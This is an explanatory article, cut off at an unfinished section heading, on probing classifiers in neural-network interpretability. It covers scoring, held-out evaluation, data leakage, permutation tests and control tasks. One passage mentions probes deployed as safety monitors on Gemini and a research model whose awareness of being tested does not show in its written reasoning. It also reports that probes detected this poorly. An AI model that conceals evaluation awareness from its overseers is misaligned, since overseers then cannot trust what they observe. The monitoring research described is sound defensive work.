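# Probing classifiers as evidence of what a neural network's representation contains

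## What a probing classifier is and what its score is taken to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the network's input. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the length of a sentence or the harmfulness of a request. The method spread through natural language processing and computer vision from about 2015, and it remains a common tool of interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Probes are easy to run, but researchers have argued for most of the method's history about what the scores mean.

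A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, mostly by computing weighted sums and passing them through simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. They come in a fixed order, so they can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text, produces one vector per layer for each word or piece of a word. In Pythia 1.4B, a small open language model with 1.4 billion weights, each vector has 2,048 numbers.

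The model starts from the same stored vector for "walk" in "She took a long walk" and "They walk to work". The later layers then mix in information from the preceding words, and the two vectors become different. A probe can test whether this difference corresponds to "walk" being a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second.

### One experiment from start to finish

The experimenter first chooses the property, here whether a word is a noun or a verb, and collects sentences in which people have already labelled the words. The experimenter then runs every sentence through the network and stores the vector for each labelled word at one chosen layer, keeping the network's weights frozen throughout. If the weights changed, the network would gradually turn into one trained to tell nouns from verbs, and the score would apply to that new network. The stored vectors are split into a training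 part, on which the probe learns to predict the label, and a held-out part, which plays no role in training the probe or choosing its settings. The held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the held-out part. Accuracy on the training part is of little use because a probe can memorise its training examples.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a short critical review of the method, gives the notation that much of the field uses. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$ (for a language model, a prediction of the next word). The representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of the property $z$. The probe's score depends on $f$, $g$, the dataset used to train $f$, and the dataset that supplied the probe's labels. A sentence such as "layer 12 scores 0.94 for part of speech" therefore leaves out the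 model, the probe and both datasets.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations. Writing $h$ for $f_l(x)$, the noun-or-verb version is

$$P(\text{verb} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where the vector $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a single extra number, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a representation had only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and training had arrived at $w = (1, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The weighted sum is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the probe predicts "verb" with a probability of 73 percent. For more than two labels the probe computes one weighted sum per label and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function: $g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Geometrically, a two-label linear probe cuts the space of activations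 in two with a flat boundary, and it succeeds when most of the nouns lie on one side and most of the verbs on the other.

A nonlinear probe puts at least one hidden layer between the activations and the prediction:

$$P(\text{verb} \mid h) = \sigma(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + c) + b)$$

Here the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ form a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and $v$ weights the results. This lets the probe separate some classes that a linear probe cannot. Suppose a word is a verb exactly when one of two activations is 1 and the other is 0, and a noun when both are 0 or both are 1. No weighted sum of the two activations separates the classes, but two hidden units do, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$ equals 1 for the verbs and 0 for the nouns. On a vector of 2,048 activations, the linear probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers,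 while a probe with 100 hidden units has 205,001, and with that many a probe may learn a fair amount by itself.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, ran a stricter version of the noun-verb experiment. They took 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb in a collection of annotated English texts. They probed within one word at a time, so that the identity of the word could not help, and first removed from every vector the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. This left whatever is peculiar to "walk" as a verb. At the deepest layer of Pythia 1.4B, linear probes still told the two uses apart with an average accuracy of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.50. When they shuffled the labels within each word, accuracy fell to 0.50. The 0.94 measures only the signal that remains without the general noun-verb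 direction, so it is not an ordinary probe score for part of speech.

### Three ways of scoring

Accuracy is the simplest score. If a probe labels 94 of 100 held-out words correctly, its accuracy is 0.94. Accuracy ignores how confident the probe was, and it means little unless we know what guessing would achieve. If 90 of the 100 words are nouns, labeling every word "noun" would score 0.90.

When the property is a number, the probe is a regression that predicts it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes a probe that predicts from a model's activations the probability the model assigns to the text up to that point. It fits the probe on 80 percent of the data and uses the other 20 percent to choose the probe's settings. A common score for such probes is R-squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a rule that always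 predicts the average. Suppose three words are at positions 2, 4 and 6 in their sentences, and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2, while those from always predicting the average, 4, add up to 8, so R-squared is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. A perfect probe scores 1, and a bad one can score below zero on held-out data.

Cross-entropy takes the probe's confidence into account. It is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the held-out words, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, and one that gives every correct label 0.6 has 0.74 bits, although both have an accuracy of 1. A probe that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 scores exactly 1 bit, which is the total uncertainty in a yes-or-no label whose two values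 are equally common. Most classification probes also minimise cross-entropy during training. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

### From word vectors to monitors

The earliest studies that fit this description probed static word vectors, which give each word in the vocabulary a single vector whatever its context. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on such vectors in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense. With one popular kind of vector, the classifiers predicted part of speech with 94.4 percent accuracy. A static vector is the same whether "walk" is a noun or a verb, so the best such a probe can do is give each word its most frequent label. In the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted facts about countries and cities from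 the vectors of their names and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*. They tested the predictions on places not used in training. On yes-or-no facts about countries they reached 90 percent accuracy, against 86 percent for always giving the more common answer. They did worse than their baseline on a country's numeric ISO code, an arbitrary number that hardly affects how people write about the country.

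Researchers then began to study the inside of trained networks. Belinkov recounts that Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) classified the hidden states of a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned, since unlike its predecessors it had no explicit component for syntax. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained probes to predict a sentence's length, its words and their order from a vector representing the whole sentence. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image recognition and gave the probe its name. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. A probe does leave the frozen network unchanged, but unlike a thermometer, it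 learns from the correct answers.

By 2026 probes had also become working equipment. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that fed into probes now running in Google's public Gemini models. Their attraction is cost. The monitored model has computed the activations anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe, and the best probes performed about as well as a separate language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) treats safety monitoring as a common production use, and also trains probes to predict, while a model is still working on a mathematics problem, whether its solution will be correct. Research uses continue alongside. *A Closer Look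 at Language Model Introspection* (2026) plants one of nine sentences in a model's activations and measures both whether a probe can tell which one it was and whether the model can. Results are not always strong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried ten probes on a model built for studying awareness of being tested that does not show in the model's written reasoning. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

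### Four claims that a good score has supported

Belinkov found that early papers took good scores as evidence of several things, such as the "quality" of a representation, its "readability" or the "extractability" of a property, often without defining these terms. Most of these interpretations amount to four claims: that the property is encoded, that it is easy to extract, that the network computed it, and that the network uses it.

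To claim that a representation *encodes* a property, in the minimal sense, is to claim that the two are statistically dependent across the inputs studied. For example, knowing the vector for "walk" changes the odds that it is a verb. The property need not be prominent. In the models that Houghton and colleagues examined, the general difference between the two classes accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of the variation among word vectors. The property also need not serve any purpose, and can be a by-product of arithmetic. Adi and colleagues found that they could predict a sentence's length from the plain average of its word vectors with an accuracy of 45 to 65 percent, against a baseline of 20 percent. This surprised them, since averaging seems to discard length. But word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the more of them one averages, the shorter the average vector tends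 to be.

Whether a property is *easy to extract* depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data as well as on the representation. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at points along ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in the picture. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 percent of the time, and the one at the last block of layers was wrong 31 percent of the time. The pixels already contain all the information about the picture that the network receives. The error fell because later layers made this information easier for a linear probe to extract.

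The claim that the network *computed* the property is stronger, and the early reasoning for it has a gap. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), in a passage that Belinkov quotes, argued that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, one should be able to extract it from the network's internal states. That is plausible, but a probing study infers the converse, that if the information can be extracted, the network computed it. The two uses of "walk" start from the same stored vector, so the layers in between must produce any difference between them at a deep layer. Either of two explanations could account for a high score. Those layers may have formed a distinction between nouns and verbs, or they may only have copied in some trace of the preceding words, "a long" in one sentence and "they" in the other, and the probe itself learned that words after "a long" are usually nouns.

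Finally, a probe's score is sometimes taken to show that the network *uses* the property, so that its output would change if the property were removed from the representation. The score cannot show this, because training a probe never involves the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists establishing that information is present as an appropriate use of probing, and claiming that the model uses it as an inappropriate one. Some applications don't require the model to use the information. The monitor that Kramár and colleagues built has to pick out requests for cyberattacks reliably and with little compute, and it can do so whether or not Gemini's answers depend on the signal that the probe detects. But someone who wants to explain why a model answered as it did needs to know whether the answer depended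 on that signal.

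## Why success on unseen inputs counts as evidence

A probe's score directly supports only the weakest of these four claims, that the representation encodes the property. A short argument from elementary probability shows why, and it applies only to examples that were not used to fit the probe. A linear probe can score perfectly on its training examples even when their labels are meaningless.

### How much a linear probe can fit by itself

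Suppose an experimenter collects $N$ vectors of $d$ activations each and labels every vector "noun" or "verb" by tossing a coin. The coin could produce any of $2^N$ labellings. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many of them a boundary can separate without a single error. For a flat boundary through the origin the number is

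$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula assumes that the vectors are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer are linearly independent. For four points in a plane, it gives $2(1+3) = 8$ of the 16 labellings.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if some separating boundary runs through the new point, because a tiny tilt can then put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so this happens for $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings. Hence $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$. Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from a single point with its two labellings, gives the sum.

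When $N$ is at most $d$, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients, which add up to $2^{N-1}$, so the boundary can separate every labelling. When $N = 2d$, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, which by symmetry add up to half the total, so the boundary can separate half of the labellings. For large $d$, the share of labellings it can separate falls abruptly around this point. With the 2,048 activations of Pythia 1.4B, a boundary can separate half of all labellings of 4,096 words, but only about one in a billion labellings of 4,500 words. (The constant $b$ in a linear probe acts as one extra dimension, which hardly changes these figures.) Cover found the same capacity of $2d$ examples for families of curved boundaries with $d$ degrees of freedom.

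In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, 100 requests that conflicted mildly with the values it was trained on. The model answered 58 more or less directly and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The probe had to predict which it would do from 8,192 activations recorded just before the reply began. Since 100 is less than 8,192, a perfect boundary exists for every one of the $2^{100}$ possible labellings, provided the vectors are in general position. A training accuracy of 100 percent would therefore have been just as certain if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. Jalal-Kamali makes this point and reports accuracy only on examples the probe had not trained on. Balanced accuracy, which averages over the two classes so that guessing gives 0.5, peaked at 0.866.

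Training accuracy is somewhat more informative when the examples greatly outnumber the activations, because no boundary will then fit random labels perfectly. But a boundary fitted to random labels still classifies them better than chance, by an amount that depends on the probe and the data.

### The argument, premise by premise

$H$ denotes the representation and $Z$ the property, both of which vary with the input. The best constant guess is the most common label, and its accuracy is that label's share, $\pi$.

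1. If $H$ and $Z$ are independent over some distribution of inputs, no fixed probe has an accuracy above $\pi$ on fresh draws from that distribution.
2. The held-out examples are fresh draws. They are independent of one another, and nothing about them influenced the probe.
3. On these examples the probe beat the best constant guess by more than luck can plausibly explain.
4. Therefore $H$ and $Z$ are dependent over that distribution.

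The opening premise has a one-line proof. A fixed probe $g$ is just a function of $H$, so if $H$ is independent of $Z$, then so is $g(H)$, and

$$P(g(H) = Z) = \sum_z P(g(H) = z)\,P(Z = z) \le \pi \sum_z P(g(H) = z) = \pi$$

For example, if 60 percent of words are nouns, a probe that answers "noun" 70 percent of the time, regardless of the correct answer, is right $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54$ percent of the time. The probe may depend on its training labels in any way. *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications* (2021) states that the algorithm's behaviour must not depend on the labels it has no access to.

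Similar inequalities hold for the other scores. If the vectors and the property are independent, no fixed probe has an expected squared error below the variance of the property, or an expected cross-entropy below the entropy of the labels. These inequalities are useful because a probe can fail to beat a constant guess in accuracy even when the vectors and the property are dependent. Suppose that half of the vectors in a dataset always belong to nouns, and the other half belong to nouns 80 percent of the time and verbs 20 percent of the time. "Noun" is the best guess for both halves, so no probe can be more accurate than one that always guesses "noun", which is right 90 percent of the time. But a probe that gives the right probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 for the best probe that ignores the vectors.

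The conclusion is also weak because the proof applies to a probe of any size, from a linear one to one with a million weights, and even to a "probe" with no training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) altered years in short biographies and had a language model break the texts into single claims. In 62 claims the model copied the altered year, and in 108 it restored the original. At the last layer, 95 percent of randomly drawn directions separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.09 and 0.91. (An AUC well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it, because one can reverse the direction.) If the claims count as independent draws, a random direction with an AUC of 0.91 is good evidence of dependence by the argument above, but it is no evidence that the direction has anything in particular to do with overriding a text. The paper therefore compares its trained probe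 with random directions as well as with chance.

The dependence between the representation and the named property may also arise through another property correlated with the named one, and it may not hold for other kinds of input. The objection that a powerful probe "could have learned anything" is relevant to claims about how the network organises its information, but it doesn't undermine the inference that the representation and the property are dependent, as long as the remaining premises hold.

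### Held-out examples that are not fresh

Test inputs are often not fresh draws, because many examples are closely related to one another. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in its earlier versions. The task was to predict, from a language model's activations, which of two replies to a request a person had preferred. One linear probe took the difference between the two replies' vectors as input. Each pair supplied two rows of data, preferred minus rejected and its exact negative, with opposite labels. A random split of the rows often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe had no constant term, so whenever it gave a training row the right sign, it also gave that row's negative the right sign. It scored 84.5 percent. When Kirin kept both rows of every pair on the same side of the split,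 a probe of the same kind scored 61.5 percent.

Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe in the same study classified each reply separately. For 74 percent of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the pair, which had the opposite label and nearly the same preceding text. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong, and its accuracy was only 21.75 percent. When the data were split by pair, so that both replies were in the same set, accuracy was 54.9 percent. The first version of the paper had presented the low score as a sign that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports the same effect in a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels, where accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a split by row and 0.56 with a split by example.

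Duplicates shared between the training and test sets are an even worse problem. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control in which the probe should have had nothing to find, but the AUC was close to 1. Some activation vectors were identical or nearly so, and copies had ended up in both sets.

The remedy is a grouped split, which assigns each family of related examples as a whole to one side. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a family:

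- **Spelling variants of a word.** *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the vectors that a small Pythia model holds for its vocabulary entries. Of the entries that belonged to a category and fell in the test part, 37 percent had a variant in the training part. Grouping the variants lowered the median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, and for one category the whole effect disappeared.
- **Questions about one person.** *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of false answers on questions about scientists. With a nonlinear probe on Llama activations, the score was 0.904 when questions about one scientist could fall on both sides and 0.765 when they could not.
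- **Attempts at one problem.** Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. With a split by attempt, 97.6 percent of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training part.

A leak can change a study's findings even when it barely changes the main score. In the mathematics experiment, the AUC for the smaller of two models was 0.817 with the leak and 0.814 without it. Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether the probe overlooks failures in which a single step ruins the attempt more often than failures that another try would have repaired. They had decided in advance to count only a difference above 0.08. The difference was 0.085 with the leaky split and 0.037 with the grouped split, so it passed the threshold only with the leak.

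Splitting by row is sometimes appropriate, though. For the questions about scientists, it estimates how well the probe does on new questions about scientists in its training data, which may be all that some applications need. The test set is then a fresh sample of questions about those same scientists, and the conclusion holds for that distribution. To claim that the activations encode the truth of answers about scientists in general, a researcher has to test the probe on newly sampled scientists.

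### Sampling error and the choice of a layer

Even on unseen examples, a probe's accuracy is only an estimate, because the sample is finite. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 70 correct answers out of 100, this is 4.6 points, and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 61 to 79 percent. If the two labels are equally common, this result is clearly better than guessing, but it is too imprecise to rank the probe above one that scores 65 percent. With the same accuracy on a thousand examples, the interval would narrow to about 67 to 73 percent. This method is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. For 99 correct answers out of 100, the interval extends above 100 percent, so a Wilson interval, which stays within the possible range, is a better choice.

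The examples must also be independent for the interval to be right. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses medical facts that each come with a correct and an incorrect answer. It computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Each draw takes both versions of a fact together, because treating them as separate observations would make the interval too narrow.

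Luck plays a larger part when the experimenter tries many probes and reports the best. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers. Suppose none of them carried any information about a property with two equally common labels, and the experimenter trained a probe on each and tested it on 100 examples. The scores would scatter around 50 percent with a standard error of 5 points. If they were independent, the best of the 80 would on average be 62 percent, about 2.4 standard errors above the middle. Reported alone, with an interval from 52 to 72 percent, that score would wrongly suggest that the layer carried information about the property. Scores from neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, so picking the best raises the score by less than this in practice.

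*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with a well-known demonstration from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" spots in its brain, because they tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. Among many combinations of layer and direction, some correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive, though according to the paper, a standard correction should remove them.

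With plenty of data, the experimenter can choose the layer on a separate validation set and use the test set only once. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing Before Answering*, with probes that predict whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contradicts itself. They split 2,391 questions into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing the layer and 20 percent for the final score, keeping the three versions of each question together. Accuracy reached 0.91 on the best models, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Their bootstrap resampled individual versions rather than whole questions, so the confidence intervals may be slightly off, but by far too little to matter with a gap that large.

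Selecting a layer by its test scores can distort a comparison as well as a single score. In the medical study, the experimenters trained probes on textbook-style questions and tested them on the same kind of facts in other styles. The average loss in AUC was 0.095 when they used test scores to pick the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they picked the layer using only textbook-style data.

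With only 100 examples, a separate test set would be very small, so cross-validation makes better use of the data. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the examples into five parts, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every example then gets a prediction from a probe that was not trained on it. But if the experimenter does this for many settings and reports the best score, the test labels have influenced the choice of probe.

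Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used pure noise to measure the bias that arises when the same cross-validation both chooses a classifier's settings and estimates its error. They created datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the classes, and tuned a support vector machine, a standard classifier, by cross-validation. On 38 percent of the datasets, the best setting had an estimated error below 30 percent, although the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on new data. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings with a second cross-validation inside each training part and uses the outer test part only to score the result, largely removed the bias.

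Jalal-Kamali used this procedure to set the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights. Each of the five outer rounds used 80 examples to train the probe and choose the penalty, and 20 to score the probe. The reported peak of 0.866 is still the best of the 20 layers recorded (every fourth one), so it slightly overstates the probe's performance. But the recorded layers from 36 to 76 all score between 0.83 and 0.87, so the choice among them can account for only a few points. Cross-validation estimates also vary a good deal when features outnumber examples, and *Estimating misclassification error* gives the common advice to repeat the procedure 10 to 30 times with different divisions of the data.

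### The permutation test

Interval formulas don't cover everything that happens in such a procedure, including the tuning and the retraining on overlapping data. A permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation of what the procedure would score if the labels meant nothing. The experimenter shuffles the labels example by example, so that each vector receives the label of some randomly chosen example, then trains and scores a new probe in exactly the same way. After $B$ such runs, of which $m$ score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

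$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the representation and the property are independent. The labels must be shuffled before training, as *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains. Shuffling only the test labels would test one trained probe, but the hypothesis is about whether any probe could have learned to do better than chance.

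The number of shuffles limits how low the p-value can go. From layer 16 onward, Jalal-Kamali's probe beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 runs allow. The simplest correction for testing 20 layers multiplies this by 20, giving 0.10, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The result misses the threshold because there were too few shuffles. The evidence itself is strong, since the probe's score of 0.866 is roughly seven standard errors above guessing. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes the same difficulty with 100 shuffles and 21 layers, where even the best layer would have needed at least 419 shuffles to pass. An experimenter can avoid the correction by recording the best layer's score in every shuffled run and comparing the real best score with those.

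More shuffles require more computation. With 1,000 shuffles, 25 layers and five folds, the experimenter has to train 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids this with ridge regression, a kind of linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. The experimenter computes the matrix once for each layer and fold, then multiplies it by each set of shuffled labels.

A permutation test does not protect against leakage. Suppose every sentence in a dataset occurs twice with the same label, and copies fall on both sides of the split. A probe that memorises its training sentences will do well on the real labels. Shuffling labels example by example gives the two copies unrelated labels, so memorising no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to chance, and the leaky score looks highly significant. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) shows that naive shuffling is invalid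 for examples that come in batches. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) instead moves the labels of whole groups, so members of a group keep a common label. With the doubled sentences, memorising copies would then raise the shuffled scores as well as the real score, and the real score would have to beat those higher shuffled scores.

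## Did the probe learn the task itself? Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorising each word's usual label, because every word in a new sentence may have appeared in the training data. If "walk" occurs in a hundred training sentences, mostly as a verb, the probe can learn to recognise the vectors for "walk" and label them all "verb". This only requires that the word be identifiable from its vector, which is generally the case.

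Researchers noticed the problem before there was a standard test for it. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), which deals with classifiers that decide whether one word names a kind of another (as "cat" names a kind of animal), calls it "lexical memorization" and credits the observation to Levy and colleagues (2015). According to *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020), Bisazza and Tump (2018) found that their probes of a translation system could predict even a random feature with high accuracy, as long as the same words occurred in the training and test data.

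A vector that identifies the word encodes its part of speech in a minimal sense. But researchers usually want to conclude that the network itself has sorted words into nouns and verbs, and the probe's score is not evidence of that if the probe learned each word's part of speech during its own training.

### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the random feature into a measuring device. They distinguish a word type, which is a word as an entry in the vocabulary, from a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. For part-of-speech tagging, the construction has three steps:

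1. Take the labels of the real task. The Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with hand-made grammatical annotation, uses 45 tags, such as NN for a singular noun and VB for the base form of a verb.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word type. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so that common tags stayed common.
3. Relabel the whole collection, including the held-out part. Every token gets the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.

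Suppose "walk" draws the tag for adverbs. It then counts as an adverb both in "She took a long walk" and in "They walk to work". The experimenter trains a fresh probe of the same kind on the same vectors, with these labels in place of the real ones. The network cannot have learned the rule, because the experimenter made it up afterwards. Knowing the tag of "walk" is no help with "stroll" either, so the probe has to store a tag for each word separately. The best score it can hope for is the share of held-out tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

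$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang's second task was predicting dependency edges. A dependency tree links each word to a parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "She took a long walk", the parent of "a" and "long" is "walk", and the parent of "She" and "walk" is "took". The probe predicts the position of each word's parent, except for the root of the tree ("took"), which has none. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. If "walk" is assigned "last", its parent is word 5 in the sentence above and word 4 in "They walk to work". Random positions would not work as control labels, because a word assigned position 12 might appear in a five-word sentence.

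### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes text in both directions and has two layers that mix in context. Most of the experiments used the first of these layers and a training set of 39,832 sentences. For dependency edges, they used a bilinear probe as the counterpart of a linear one. It scores each word in the sentence as a possible parent of a given word by combining the two words' vectors through one learned matrix. The nonlinear probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units by default. Hewitt and Liang then looked for settings that kept real accuracy high while lowering control accuracy. Each cell below gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in percent or percentage points.

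| Task and probe | Default settings | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
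| Edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

The probe with one hidden layer scores a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on real tags, but more than 21 points higher on random tags. It can memorise an arbitrary tag for each of the words that make up nearly all of the text, so its small advantage on real tags may well come from what the probe learned rather than from the representation. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. This fits Cover's result that a flat boundary can separate random labels for about twice as many data points as there are activations, since a few thousand common words make up most of any English text and a probe can label most of it correctly by memorising their tags.

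For dependency edges, the nonlinear probes have a real advantage in accuracy, 92.3 or 93.9 percent against 89.0. But the probe with one hidden layer does slightly better on the random behaviours than on the grammar. (The running text of the paper gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. According to the paper's own table, that is the figure with dropout, and the default is 6.6.)

The most effective remedy for tagging was a small hidden layer. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Researchers normally used far more than ten units, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of units are needlessly large. Training on 10 percent or 1 percent of the sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn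 than a word list. For dependency edges, training on so few sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks at the right strength, but that strength had to be found by trial and error.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the tagging probes with hidden layers, from 4.5 to 4.1 in one and from 4.2 to 3.4 in the other, but raised the bilinear probe's selectivity by 10 points. Dropout and similar methods are meant to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that stores one tag per word type has almost no such gap, because its word list works just as well on new sentences.

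### The same accuracy from different layers

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that starts from ELMo's trained static word vectors and mixes in context using random weights. The table gives the results for tagging.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
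| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network with random weights, and the nonlinear probe is slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer could have learned about parts of speech and still produce these scores. A word's identity is a strong clue to its tag, and a probe can pick it up easily from the untrained network. Word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6 percent there must be relying on something else that the network learned in training.

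The explanation is plausible, but selectivity supports it only indirectly. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control accuracy, which is 75.7 for the untrained network, 71.2 for the first layer and 65.2 for the second. From the first layer to the second, real accuracy falls by 0.6 points and control accuracy by 6.0. The second layer is therefore more selective only because the word is harder to identify from it. A layer that scrambled word identity and changed nothing else would also have higher selectivity. The pattern doesn't hold for every probe either, although the paper's text presents it as consistent. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

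### Objections to selectivity

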